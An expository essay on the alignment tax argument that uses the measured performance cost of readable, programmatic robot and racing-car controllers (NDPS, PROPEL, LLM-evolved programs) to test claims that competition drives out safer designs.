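# The performance cost of interpretable robot control as a test of the alignment tax argument

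## Alignment taxes, readable robot programs and the argument from competition

An alignment tax is the money, time or performance a developer gives up to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system safe, or to get it to do what people want. A common argument in AI safety holds that competition drives out developers who accept this tax, because customers choose cheaper or more capable products. The argument is hard to test because companies seldom sell the same system both with and without the alignment work.

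Robots allow a closer comparison because an engineer can run the same machine on the same task with a short, readable program and then with a neural network whose workings nobody can read directly, and measure the difference in performance. Readability is only one part of safety, but the performance given up for it can be measured, and readable designs have been sold in several industries for long enough to show whether they last.

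### Policies written as programs and policies stored as weights

A robot's *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does. A thermostat, for example, has a very simple policy of heating only when the temperature is below 19 degrees. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) define a policy π as any function from histories to actions, where the history at step k is the sequence of observations and actions so far, h = (o₀, a₀, …, aₖ₋₁, oₖ). They measure a policy's quality by its expected total reward, R(π) = E[Σ γⁱRᵢ], where Rᵢ is the reward at step i and the constant γ sets how much later rewards count. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that search for a policy with a high R by trial and error.

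A *programmatic policy* is a policy written as code that people can read. Verma and colleagues searched for such programs in a car-racing simulator, and the one they found for the accelerator fits in three lines. If the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line (in the simulator's units), the target engine-speed reading is 0.44; otherwise it is 0.40. The program then adds three terms: 3.97 times the present gap between target and reading, 0.01 times the sum of recent gaps, and 48.79 times the latest drop in engine speed. This is a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, a type that has run industrial machinery for decades. The program uses only two of the car's 29 sensor readings, and anyone who reads it can see that nothing about the road ahead affects the accelerator.

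A *neural policy* for the same car takes in the same 29 numbers, multiplies and combines them through layers of learned weights, and outputs a steering angle and an accelerator setting. No line in it corresponds to "ease off when away from the centre", even if the car behaves that way. Verma and colleagues first trained a network of this kind and used it as a teacher. They fixed a template for the allowed programs, which they call a sketch, and searched within it for the program whose outputs were closest to the network's. Their programs drove worse than the networks, by an amount that depends on the track.

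Requiring readable programs can lower performance because they are a subset of all possible policies, and the best policy in a subset can never beat the best in the whole set. For example, *DiPRL* (2026), which presents a method for learning programs by gradual training, uses a language with if-else branches but no loops. It acknowledges that when a task's best solution needs a loop, the result may be a readable but second-rate program. But training may not find the best possible policy, and a narrow language can help the search. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) makes this point about sample efficiency, the amount of practice that learning needs, arguing that a language with the right building blocks can make a problem easier to solve. A policy that wins on the training track may also lose on a new one. Measurement is therefore needed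 to determine whether readability helps or hurts performance, and by how much.

### Readable, verifiable, safe and aligned

A controller can be readable without being safe, though people often speak as though readability guaranteed safety. Four separate properties are involved, and a system can have some without the others.

A policy is *readable* if a person can follow it from observation to action and predict what it will do. This depends largely on the notation. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) gives a rule for ordering jobs in a workshop. The rule computes a weighted sum of features of the current situation and, if the sum is above zero, gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. The number of operations ready to start has a weight of +1.20, and the variability of operation times has a weight of −1.84. A reader can tell from the signs that the rule avoids the long jobs when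 operation times vary a lot, which seems a real gain over a neural network. But neither *Scheduling That Speaks* nor *DiPRL* tested its programs on human readers; both leave such studies to future work. In this literature, "readable" usually describes the notation rather than how well people understood the programs when they read them.

A policy is *verifiable* if a tool can prove that some property holds for every input, for instance that the steering command never leaves a given range. Verma and colleagues list this as a benefit in its own right, and it is distinct from readability. A tool may easily verify a decision tree with fifty thousand branches, even though the tree is far too large for a person to follow. A ten-line program may be easy to read but very hard to verify if it has awkward arithmetic inside a loop.

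*Safe* means that the risk of harm is acceptably low. A proof alone can't establish this, because it covers only the property someone specified. The accelerator program above is completely readable, but nothing in it would slow the car for an obstacle.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described alignment in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours as building AI systems that try to do what we want them to do. The question of alignment barely arises for a three-line controller, which hardly tries to do anything. It does arise for systems that plan. Being readable is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a system to be aligned. For this reason, Rohin Shah left interpretability off his list of solutions in *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, a survey of the field. He treats it as an aid to nearly all of them, because people who understand what a system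 is doing can correct it better and can more easily find the situations in which it would go wrong.

The *interpretability tax* is the part of the alignment tax that comes from requiring a design people can read and check. Christiano's interview describes an extreme case, in which an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that no human can follow. The humans can approve the design without understanding it, or they can refuse whatever they do not understand and permanently give up many of the things the AI could have done for them. A readable robot program that is a few seconds slower per lap is a very mild case of the same tradeoff.

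### The kinds of tax

*Alignment Tax*, an entry by markovial and others on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, includes developer time, extra computing, money and lost performance in the tax. It describes two extremes. If the tax is zero, the aligned system does everything the unaligned one does, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. If the tax is total, alignment makes the system useless, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none.

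For the cases in between, Christiano distinguishes two responses. The first is to get actors to bear the tax, which according to the EA Forum's entry means persuading them individually or helping groups coordinate to bear it together. The second is to reduce the tax, by researching methods that are easy to align or by making existing methods easier to align. In the diagram from his talk *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Christiano places much policy work under the first response. Shah summarised the purpose of that work as improving the ability to bear technical taxes.

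Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, described three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A *performance tax* is a drop in some capability compared with the unaligned baseline. A *development tax* is the effort and expense of alignment, such as researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who give feedback. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the time it takes to turn a trained model into one fit to release. Leike thinks most of the development tax does not depend on the size of the model, so it matters less for a big project, whereas a performance tax recurs every time somebody uses the product.

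For performance, he proposes a measure that can be converted into money. The tax is the percentage of extra computing the aligned model needs at the time of use to match the baseline's score. A model that must always generate two answers and keep the better one (best-of-2) uses twice the computing, so its tax is 100%. The measure suits language models, because more computing usually improves their answers, but it works poorly for a three-line accelerator program, which gives the same answer when run twice. For robots, one has to state the loss in the units of the task, such as lap time, parts per hour or crashes.

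Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, and customers who reach a model through a programming interface can switch easily. His example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with conservative safeguards that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards, and more people adopted them. He adds that this is only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways. He thinks a much higher tax could be acceptable where developers are not competing for a market. If an AI's alignment research would cost 1% of the next model's budget without a tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which a developer could well accept.

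In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano sounds more relaxed about the same figure. He thinks society could probably cope if safe systems were 10% less efficient than unsafe ones, but doubts that it could cope with a tenfold difference. He estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply unsafe systems' share of influence by 30 to 1,000 in a decade. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Leike is asking what a seller can survive when no common standard exists, while Christiano is counting on researchers to prefer safe projects and on leading jurisdictions to slightly hinder unsafe ones. Both views imply that a 90% tax is clearly too high, while a 10% tax is open to debate.

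How much any of these disadvantages matters depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes competitiveness in performance, cost and date of arrival, and describes scenarios in which different ones decide the outcome. If AI improves explosively once it passes a threshold, the outcome depends almost entirely on date, and a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price but 100 days late will lose. If AI takes over the economy gradually over decades, cost and performance decide the outcome and a delay hardly matters. In a long political struggle between factions, the best adviser wins even if it is expensive. Kokotajlo also asks how much a competitor gains by sacrificing things that humans value. He finds it plausible that the gains are small, in which case only very intense competition would put developers who refuse to make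 such sacrifices at a disadvantage.

### The argument in premises

Put as premises, the argument from competition runs like this:

1. The safe design performs worse than the unsafe one.
2. Buyers can see performance, and they can switch.
3. Part of the harm from the unsafe design falls on people other than the buyer and the maker.
4. No rule binds all sellers to the safe design.
5. So the safe design disappears.

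The premises have decent support in the case of advanced AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms fall on third parties, and that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It also notes that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. Christiano goes further in the interview and calls competitive pressure in some sense the only reason there is a problem. He then partly retracts this, saying that people want nicer things next year whether or not a rival is pressing them, and that without competition the problem might be a third as large.

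Even so, the conclusion does not quite follow without two further assumptions, which people tend to leave unstated. One is that buyers are alike, so a design that loses one customer loses them all. The other is that the only choice is between two complete designs, with nothing in between. Where readable designs have survived, it is mostly because one of these assumptions was false or because a rule was introduced.

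### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal version of the worry, models developers but not customers. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The winner gets 1 if its AI works, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, a number from 0 (it does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

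The model's results depend largely on μ. When μ is large, the teams differ so much in skill that a little corner-cutting rarely changes who wins, but when it is small, corner-cutting decides the race.

Take the case in which no team knows anybody's capability, its own included. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each such gain is worth s times enmity, the difference between winning safely and watching a rival do so. Against that, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now bears an extra risk ε. The team stops cutting when the two effects balance, which gives

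s = μ / (n × enmity),

or full safety if that ratio is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues solve two further cases in the same spirit. In one, each team knows only its own capability, and the weak teams take the risks. In the other, all capabilities are public, and the leader cuts safety according to how closely the second team follows. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 2:

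| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk in every case. Adding teams also raises it whenever capabilities are either public or wholly unknown. When each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, however, adding teams lowers the risk, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so information that would help a team plan also raises the danger.

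Teams in the model can skimp on safety even though a disaster would wipe out the winner's payoff along with everyone else's. Harm to outsiders therefore makes a race worse, but a race can start without it. However, two teams at μ = 2 who know neither their own strength nor the other's take every precaution, because the advantage of skimping is too small to be worth the risk. Whether competitors abandon a safety measure depends on how large a disadvantage it creates compared with everything else that separates them, and this is also true of robot controllers.

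Otherwise the model fits robots loosely. It has one prize, one moment of decision and no buyers, whereas a maker of robot arms sells to thousands of factories year after year. It mostly describes a time-to-deployment tax. Later work has loosened some of the assumptions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep choosing how fast to advance under a common risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold a moderate pace. This last result is in tension with the earlier finding that ignorance is safest, though secrecy may make a single race safer and still undermine restraint between firms that compete for years.

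People in a laboratory behave roughly as the models suggest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which players chose between safe and unsafe development. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. Players also reacted to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This suggests that a trailing firm is the most likely to drop a design that slows it down.

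### Replies in principle

Medicines would be far more dangerous than they are if competition always stripped out safety, because drug makers gain a great deal from reaching the market early. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that these firms do not race to the bottom on safety because they already bear most of the cost of failures. Customers avoid products they believe to be dangerous, courts award damages, and regulators refuse approval. Together these raise "the bottom" to a level that most people accept, and firms still compete above it.

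Askell and colleagues expect all three incentives to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model any more than airline passengers can inspect flight software, and the developers themselves may not know how risky their system is. Many victims are not customers, such as defendants harmed by a biased tool for pre-trial risk assessment. Liability is limited because a company cannot pay more in damages than it and its insurers can cover. Regulators often lack the technical understanding they need, and AI companies can move to another country. But Askell and colleagues grant that being first may bring little or no advantage, since late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. In that case, companies would have much less reason to race.

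Most safety measures depend on buyers and regulators being well informed, but a readable design also helps inform them. A factory, inspector or court that can read a robot's program can judge the risk before an accident. This information helps the market put a price on safety, which is part of the benefit of accepting the interpretability tax.

Competition may even increase safety when the buyers are businesses that lose money from failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models one provider that supplies a language model to firms that build products on it. Unsafe behaviour costs those firms money, so they will pay higher fees for a safer model, and more competition among them generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. Audits and fines raise the investment further but cut profits and may slow adoption. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, at the public's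 expense. The provider's incentive depends entirely on costs that reach the paying firms, so it does not protect outsiders such as pedestrians.

Another reply is that the tax is zero or negative. Some safety work pays for itself within months, which people in the field call an *alignment windfall*. The usual example is training language models on human feedback. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred the model trained to follow instructions over models of similar size without that training. A readable controller could also bring a windfall if technicians repair it faster or if it works better in conditions outside its training. But windfalls alone are not a full reply, because a company that adopts safety measures because they are profitable will stop when further measures are not.

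In the most unusual reply, *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether a user needs an aligned AI if several misaligned ones compete for her attention. Their example is a doctor who consults diagnostic models from rival drug companies. Each model favours good treatment but also its sponsor's drug. The biases point in different directions and cancel out when averaged over all the companies. The general condition is that the user's preferences lie close to some weighted average of the AIs' preferences (inside or near their *convex hull*), even if no single AI's preferences are close to hers.

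Collina and colleagues prove three results under this condition, for providers who each commit in advance to how their AI will converse. If a perfectly aligned AI could have led the user to her best action, then in every equilibrium she does as well as she would have with that AI. A less sophisticated user, who reports her current estimates and then picks probabilistically among the better-looking actions, does nearly as well under somewhat different assumptions about the information. A user who tests all the AIs and then uses only the best one also does nearly as well, without any assumptions about the information. To see whether the condition is realistic, the researchers had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, which stood in for the human, and under up to 100 rewordings of it, which stood in for imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted average of the stand-in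 AIs' judgments matched the stand-in human's judgments much better than the best individual AI did.

The result removes one reason for despair about markets, but it addresses only part of the argument from competition. If every provider is biased in the same direction, such as towards keeping users online longer, no average of them cancels the bias. The guarantee also covers only the user, while the premise about external harm concerns people outside the conversation, who have no part in the game.

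### A choice rule for a single buyer

A small inequality brings these considerations together. Let g be the performance a buyer gives up by taking the readable design. Let r be what readability saves that buyer, through quicker repairs, fewer accidents on its own premises or easier training of staff. Let e be what the law adds, as fines or damages that the opaque design would bring or as sales it would forfeit. All three are in the same units, for instance percent of the value of the task. The buyer takes the readable design if

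r + e ≥ g.

Suppose g = 10, r = 2 and e = 0. (The numbers here and below are illustrative, not measured.) Because 2 is less than 10, the buyer takes the opaque design, and if all buyers are like this one, the argument from competition holds. Three changes reverse the outcome.

*Niche survival* means that a readable design persists among buyers who lose little by using it or gain much from it. A workshop with a simple, repetitive task may lose only g = 3 by using the readable program, and may save r = 5 because an hour's stoppage is expensive there. Since 5 exceeds 3, this buyer keeps the readable program while the rest of the market abandons it. If neural policies improve until g exceeds 5, this buyer abandons it too.

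A *hybrid design* uses an opaque learned part for most of the control and a readable part to plan, check or limit it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one in which a readable program serves as a safety shield and takes over when the learned agent chooses an action that may lead into an unsafe region. Because the learned part handles nearly all of the control, g might drop to 1, and the original r = 2 would then be enough. But r may drop too, because a buyer who can read only the shield cannot diagnose the rest. If r falls to 0.5, the fully opaque design wins.

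*Regulatory survival* means that a law, a certification rule or liability makes up the difference. With g = 10 and r = 2 as before, a rule worth e = 9 brings the left side to 11, and the buyer chooses the readable design with no change in the technology. A ban on the opaque design is equivalent to an e larger than any g.

The inequality includes harm to outsiders only if e accounts for it. Suppose failures of the opaque design cause bystanders a loss of 9. Counting everyone, the readable design then brings a benefit of 11 and a loss of 10, but the buyer receives only 2 of that benefit and still rejects it. This is the market failure that the argument describes, and a liability rule that charges the full 9 would correct it. But if bystanders lose only 3, the total benefit is 5 against the same loss of 10, and dropping the readable design is the right decision for society as well as for the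 buyer. So the disappearance of a readable design does not by itself show that competition has done damage.

The rule is crude. It treats r as known, but buyers can read g on the specification sheet and may learn r only after something has failed, so they probably undervalue readability. The rule also leaves out development cost and delay, which one would have to convert into the same units and add to g. It still indicates what to look for in a real industry, and four questions follow from it.

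How much did the readable design reduce performance, add development work or cause delay? The distinction matters because a 2% gap in lap time and a two-year wait for certification put pressure on different people.

If the buyer bears the harm when the opaque design fails, r may be enough, but if a passenger, a patient or someone crossing the road bears it, the outcome depends on e.

By which route, if any, did the readable design stay in use: a niche, a hybrid or a rule?

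A product may still have its name, its certificate and a page of readable code after the decisions that matter have moved into the weights, where a person can't read them.

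## Simulated racing cars controlled by short programs

One of the clearest measurements of the interpretability tax comes from The Open Racing Car Simulator (TORCS), a racing game that AI researchers use as a test bed. In 2018, Verma and colleagues compared their short programs with neural networks on the same tracks in the game's practice mode, where a controller only has to steer and accelerate, without planning pit stops. The comparison measures the lost performance in seconds per lap, but it has little bearing on external harm because simulated crashes don't injure anyone.

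### Searching for a program that can drive

These programs are built from PID controllers, each of which pushes one reading towards a target. In a car's cruise control, for example, the proportional term presses the accelerator harder the further the speed is below the target. On a hill, this term alone leaves the car a little slow, because the push shrinks as the gap does. The integral term adds up the recent gaps, so the push keeps increasing while the car is too slow. The derivative term responds to how fast the speed is changing and eases off the accelerator before the car overshoots.

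Verma and colleagues wanted a program that uses if-then rules to switch between such controllers, but they did not know which sensors it should read, when it should switch or what numbers it should use. Their template left these details open, and their method, neurally directed program search (NDPS), filled them in by imitating a neural network.

They began by recording what this network, the neural driver, did over one lap. The search generated a pool of programs whose outputs resembled the network's, raced them, and started from the one with the highest reward. It then repeated a cycle. The current program drove a lap, and for each situation on that lap the network supplied the action it would have taken. The search added these pairs to its set of examples H, generated programs with a structure similar to the current one, and tuned their numbers. From these it picked the program e whose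 outputs were closest to those of the network N, meaning the one with the smallest value of

Σ ‖e(h) − N(h)‖, summed over every history h in H.

The cycle ended when the reward stopped rising. Searching directly for a high reward works badly because a small edit to a program can change its lap time erratically. It is easier to reduce the difference between the program's driving and a good driver's.

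The search needed examples from the program's own laps. A good driver never heads for the wall, so recordings of its laps don't show how to recover, which a program that copies the driver slightly wrongly soon has to do. Without these examples, twelve hours of search produced no program that could finish a race on either of the two tracks. The same happened without the template. Without a network to imitate, the search found a slow program for the easier track, CG-Speedway-1 (127 seconds a lap), and none for the harder one, Aalborg. The researchers therefore had to train the opaque network before they could search for a readable program, which added a development tax.

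### Reading the accelerator program

The Aalborg accelerator program aims for an engine-speed reading of 0.44 near the centre line and 0.40 elsewhere. Suppose the car is off the centre line and the reading has been steady at 0.38 for five steps, the full history the program stores. The reading is 0.02 below the target, so the proportional term is 3.97 × 0.02, or about 0.079. The five gaps add up to 0.10, which the program multiplies by 0.01 to get 0.001. The derivative term is zero because the reading is steady, so the output is about 0.080. On the centre line the gap would be 0.06 and the output about 0.241, three times as much.

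If the reading has just risen from 0.37 to 0.38, the derivative term becomes 48.79 × (−0.01), or about −0.49, and the output falls to −0.41. This small rise in engine speed outweighs everything else in the program. The program's main effect is therefore to resist sudden changes in engine speed, which is easy to miss without working through the numbers.

The steering program is even simpler: one PID controller that pushes the car's distance from the centre line towards zero, with multipliers of 0.97, 0.05 and 49.98. Like the accelerator program, it has no information about the next bend, so the car can only correct its line after it has drifted. This is probably one reason it has to go slowly.

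When the researchers banned if-then rules, the lap time rose only from 61.56 to 61.60 seconds on CG-Speedway-1, but by about six seconds on Aalborg.

### The price in lap time and what it bought

On CG-Speedway-1, the program took 61.56 seconds a lap and the neural driver took 54.27, so the program was 13% slower. On Aalborg, the harder track, the program took 158.87 seconds and the neural driver took 109.66, so the program was 45% slower. These slowdowns are performance taxes in Leike's sense. The percentage was more than three times as high on Aalborg, so testing only on the easier track would badly underestimate the tax.

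However, the program drove more smoothly than the network. The standard deviation of its steering commands on CG-Speedway-1 was 0.13, against 0.60 for the network, and the difference on Aalborg was similar. The program was also less affected by faulty sensors. Verma and colleagues blocked the engine-speed and position sensors with a probability of 50%. Even though these are the only two sensors the programs use, the program drove 1,976 metres on CG-Speedway-1 before crashing, compared with 21 metres for the network.

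The most striking benefit was on new tracks. The researchers tested both drivers on four tracks that neither had trained on, and the program completed laps on all four while the network crashed on every one. For several years, people cited this result as evidence that programs generalise better than networks.

*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* tests another explanation, that the programs survived because they were slow. The neural driver's reward at each moment was

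β × V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|,

where V is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and d its distance from the centre line. The original experiments used β = 1. Setting β to 0.5 halves the reward for forward speed and leaves the penalties for drifting unchanged, so the network learns to drive more cautiously. Of the cautious networks that learned to finish the easier training track, 76% and 69% also finished its two unseen tracks. All of those that learned Aalborg finished both of the others. Their lap times on the four new tracks were close to the program's on three and 33 seconds faster on the fourth.

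The network could therefore become about as robust by slowing down, so a buyer should not attribute that robustness to readability. But only 13 of 30 cautious networks learned to finish the easier training track, and only 4 of 15 learned to finish Aalborg. On the easier track they averaged 77 seconds a lap, slower than the program.

### Proofs about short programs

A short program is also easier to verify. Verma and colleagues used standard tools to prove that if the last six engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total, the accelerator command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. A reader can check this bound roughly by hand. The derivative term can shift by at most 48.79 × 0.006, or 0.29. Crossing the edge of the centre line moves the target by 0.04, which adds 3.97 × 0.04, or 0.16. The remaining terms add less than 0.03, so the total is at most about 0.48.

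They could not do the same for the neural driver. It had three layers of 600 units each, and researchers had tested the best-known tool for verifying networks only on layers of up to 300 units.

The proofs were modest, however. A second showed that the accelerator command always lies between −54.53 and 53.03, a bound that the researchers call "not very useful" because the simulator limits commands to a much narrower range. Neither proof establishes that the car stays on the road. Proving that would require a mathematical model of the car and the track as well as the program.

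### PROPEL and the price of a crash

The 2018 method imitates a fixed network, so it copies the network's faults and cannot adjust the network to avoid manoeuvres that a program cannot reproduce. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) introduced a successor, PROPEL, that alternates between neural training and program imitation. It starts with a program π, in these experiments a simple PID controller that the researchers supplied. It then trains a neural correction f, so that the car follows π + λf, where λ is a number that keeps the correction small. Next, in a step called projection, it searches for a new program that imitates this improved driver. The new program has no neural part and becomes the starting point for the next round.

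The researchers proved that, under idealised conditions, the average gap between PROPEL's programs and the best possible program is of the order of

σ√(1/T + ε) + β,

where T is the number of rounds, σ the noise in the neural training, ε the error in turning a driver back into a program, and β (unrelated to the β in the reward) the bias in the training signal. The useful point is that errors from one projection do not pile up over later rounds. The proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, roughly a bowl with no false bottoms, and nothing guarantees this for a racing car.

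They trained each kind of driver 25 times on each of five tracks. The table gives the median lap time in seconds, followed by the share of training runs whose driver crashed. The last column is for a version of PROPEL that produces regression trees, which are branching series of comparisons that end in a number.

| Track | Neural driver | 2018 method | PROPEL program | PROPEL tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
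| G-Track | 78.82 / 0.24 | 108.25 / 0.24 | 93.67 / 0.04 | 78.33 / 0.04 |
| E-Road | 89.71 / 0.28 | 126.80 / 0.28 | 119.17 / 0.04 | 79.39 / 0.04 |
| Aalborg | 101.06 / 0.40 | 163.25 / 0.40 | 147.28 / 0.12 | 109.83 / 0.16 |
| Ruudskogen | no median / 0.68 | no median / 0.68 | 124.58 / 0.16 | 118.80 / 0.24 |
| Alpine-2 | no median / 0.92 | no median / 0.92 | 256.59 / 0.16 | 236.01 / 0.36 |

On G-Track, the PROPEL program was 19% slower than the neural driver but crashed much less often. If a crash adds a penalty of c seconds, the program's adjusted time is 93.67 + 0.04c seconds and the network's is 78.82 + 0.24c. These are equal when c is about 74, so the program is better if a crash is worse than losing 74 seconds. The same calculation gives thresholds of 123 seconds for E-Road and 165 for Aalborg.

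The crash figures are shares of training runs, though, not risks per lap. A crash figure of 0.24 means that 6 of the 25 runs produced a driver that crashed. An engineer can test the drivers and discard the bad ones. On G-Track, it takes an average of 1.3 training runs to get a network that finishes, compared with just over one for a program. On Alpine-2, it takes 12.5 compared with 1.2. For a buyer who can test drivers before use, the network's crashes mostly mean more training runs during development. Once the buyer has a network that finishes reliably, choosing the program instead adds 15 seconds a lap with no compensating benefit.

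Two features of the experiment favoured the programs. The neural baseline was weak, since only one of the training methods the researchers tried, deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), learned to finish these tracks. PROPEL also started from a PID controller that was very slow (313 seconds on G-Track) but never crashed. When the researchers started PROPEL from a neural driver instead, its programs crashed in 48% of runs on Aalborg, 68% on Ruudskogen and 92% on Alpine-2, no better than the networks. Much of the reliability therefore came from the starting controller. This is still partly a benefit of readable code, because an engineer can write a slow, safe PID controller in a few minutes but cannot write the weights of a network by hand.

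PROPEL's results also weaken the earlier claim about new tracks. With five tracks, there are 20 ways to train on one and test on another. The typical program finished in only 10 of them, compared with 5 for the typical tree and 2 for the typical network.

### Programs written by language models

The template was a heavy restriction because someone had to know in advance that PID controllers would suit the task. Newer methods instead let a language model write ordinary Python, using it in place of random mutation in an evolutionary search. They keep a pool of programs, score each in the simulator, and show some of the better ones to the model, which writes new variants. The best variants enter the pool, and the cycle repeats.

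Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, also gave the model pictures of what each program had done, to show where a car had left the road, for example. They compared the results with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard way to train neural policies, and allowed both methods the same number of simulator episodes. In Lunar Lander, the controller fires a spacecraft's engines to reach a landing pad, and a score above 1 on the training cases means every landing succeeded. In Car Racing, the controller drives using a small camera image, and a perfect score is 100.

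| Task | Program | PPO network |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, training cases | 1.090 | 1.032 |
| Lunar Lander, new cases | 0.819 | 0.846 |
| Car Racing, training tracks | 98.07 | 99.21 |
| Car Racing, new tracks | 96.36 | 94.55 |

Each method scores higher in two of the comparisons, and no gap is larger than 6%. The performance tax has almost disappeared on these two tasks. The pictures seem to have helped, since the same kind of search without them scored only 79.29 on new Car Racing tracks.

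*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, January 2026) reports a less favourable result. Its evolved 59-line program for Lunar Lander earned an average reward of 143.6, a third less than PPO's 214. The program's logic is easy to follow. It divides the descent into three bands of height and fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 1.0 in the top band, 0.5 in the middle or 0.2 near the ground, in the simulator's own units. In each band it also corrects tilt or sideways drift.

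The program landed successfully 70% of the time and PPO 60%, which Guo and colleagues present as an advantage on tasks that either succeed or fail. If these figures come from the ten episodes the researchers used to score each program, the difference is a single landing, and I would not put much weight on it.

### Limits of the language and limits of the search

A program can perform worse than a neural network either because the permitted language can't express a good enough program, or because a better program exists and the search missed it. Only the limits of the language permanently reduce the performance of readable programs, since better search methods could find the programs that were missed.

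The racing results show limits of both the search and the programming language. PROPEL's programs use a simplified version of the 2018 language, so their better lap times must come from better search. PROPEL closed half of the gap between the 2018 programs and the neural driver on G-Track, about a quarter on Aalborg and about a fifth on E-Road. The remaining gap on Aalborg and E-Road could come from either limit. PROPEL's trees matched or beat the neural driver on G-Track and E-Road, so a different symbolic form can remove the gap, although a tree that drives well may be too large to read.

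Separating the two properly requires knowing the best program that the language allows. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, looked for it in 13 small tasks, such as blackjack and crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole. They limited the policy to a decision tree with at most seven comparisons and wrote the problem as equations and inequalities for a solver that, given enough time, finds the best such tree and proves that no other is better. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the best possible policy of any size, the best small tree scored at least 0.95 on all seven tasks for which the solver finished its proof within two hours. The limits of the language itself therefore reduced the score by 5% or less on these tasks.

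Imitation did much worse on some of the 13 tasks. On the largest frozen lake, a tree that imitated the perfect policy scored 0.19, while the solver's tree scored 0.68. The imitating tree used some of its few comparisons to copy the perfect policy's moves in a part of the lake that the tree never reached. The 2018 racing method also relies on imitation, so some of its 13% and 45% may have the same cause. But the seven solved tasks are probably the easy ones, and the solver needs a complete description of the task, which nobody has for a real robot.

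Another weakness of the search is that language models write sensible-looking control code but are bad at guessing its constants. Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, used a language model to choose each program's structure and a numerical optimiser to tune its constants. The score for a simulated four-legged robot rose from 62.1 to 181.3, and for a simulated pendulum from 533 to 591. Both methods could produce the same programs, so the whole improvement came from better search. The study did not include a neural policy for comparison, so the remaining tax is unknown.

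More computation and better models also help. Guo and colleagues raised their average reward from 66.6 to 143.6 by increasing the number of requests to the language model from about 45 to about 200. Hu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with the newer GPT-5-mini and reached a perfect score on the Car Racing training tracks. Both models are now old, so the part of the tax that comes from weak search has probably shrunk further.

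Programs outperform neural networks on some tasks. The rules for ordering workshop jobs in *Scheduling That Speaks* beat neural methods on standard test problems, even after only 100 training episodes. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* proposes a sparse maze as another test. A language model wrote a standard search algorithm that solved mazes of any size, while the neural networks scored about 0.1 out of 1. However, the algorithm assumes that it can jump between distant squares, so the comparison was not quite even.

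### Whether people can read the programs

All of this assumes that the programs are readable. Researchers have mostly asserted that they are, offering one printed program as support. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, note that nobody had evaluated the claim systematically. They also point out that a neural network is itself a program in a language for adding layers and units, so being a program cannot be enough to make a policy readable.

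In their test, one language model reads a program and explains it in plain words, without going line by line. Another model sees only the explanation and a description of the programming language, and tries to rebuild the program. If the rebuilt version behaves like the original, the original counts as readable. The researchers applied this to 20 computer-generated programs for a strategy game, and the rebuilt programs chose the same action as the originals 94% of the time. A different program picked at random from the same 20 agreed with the original 73% of the time, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds, but the difference is still clear.

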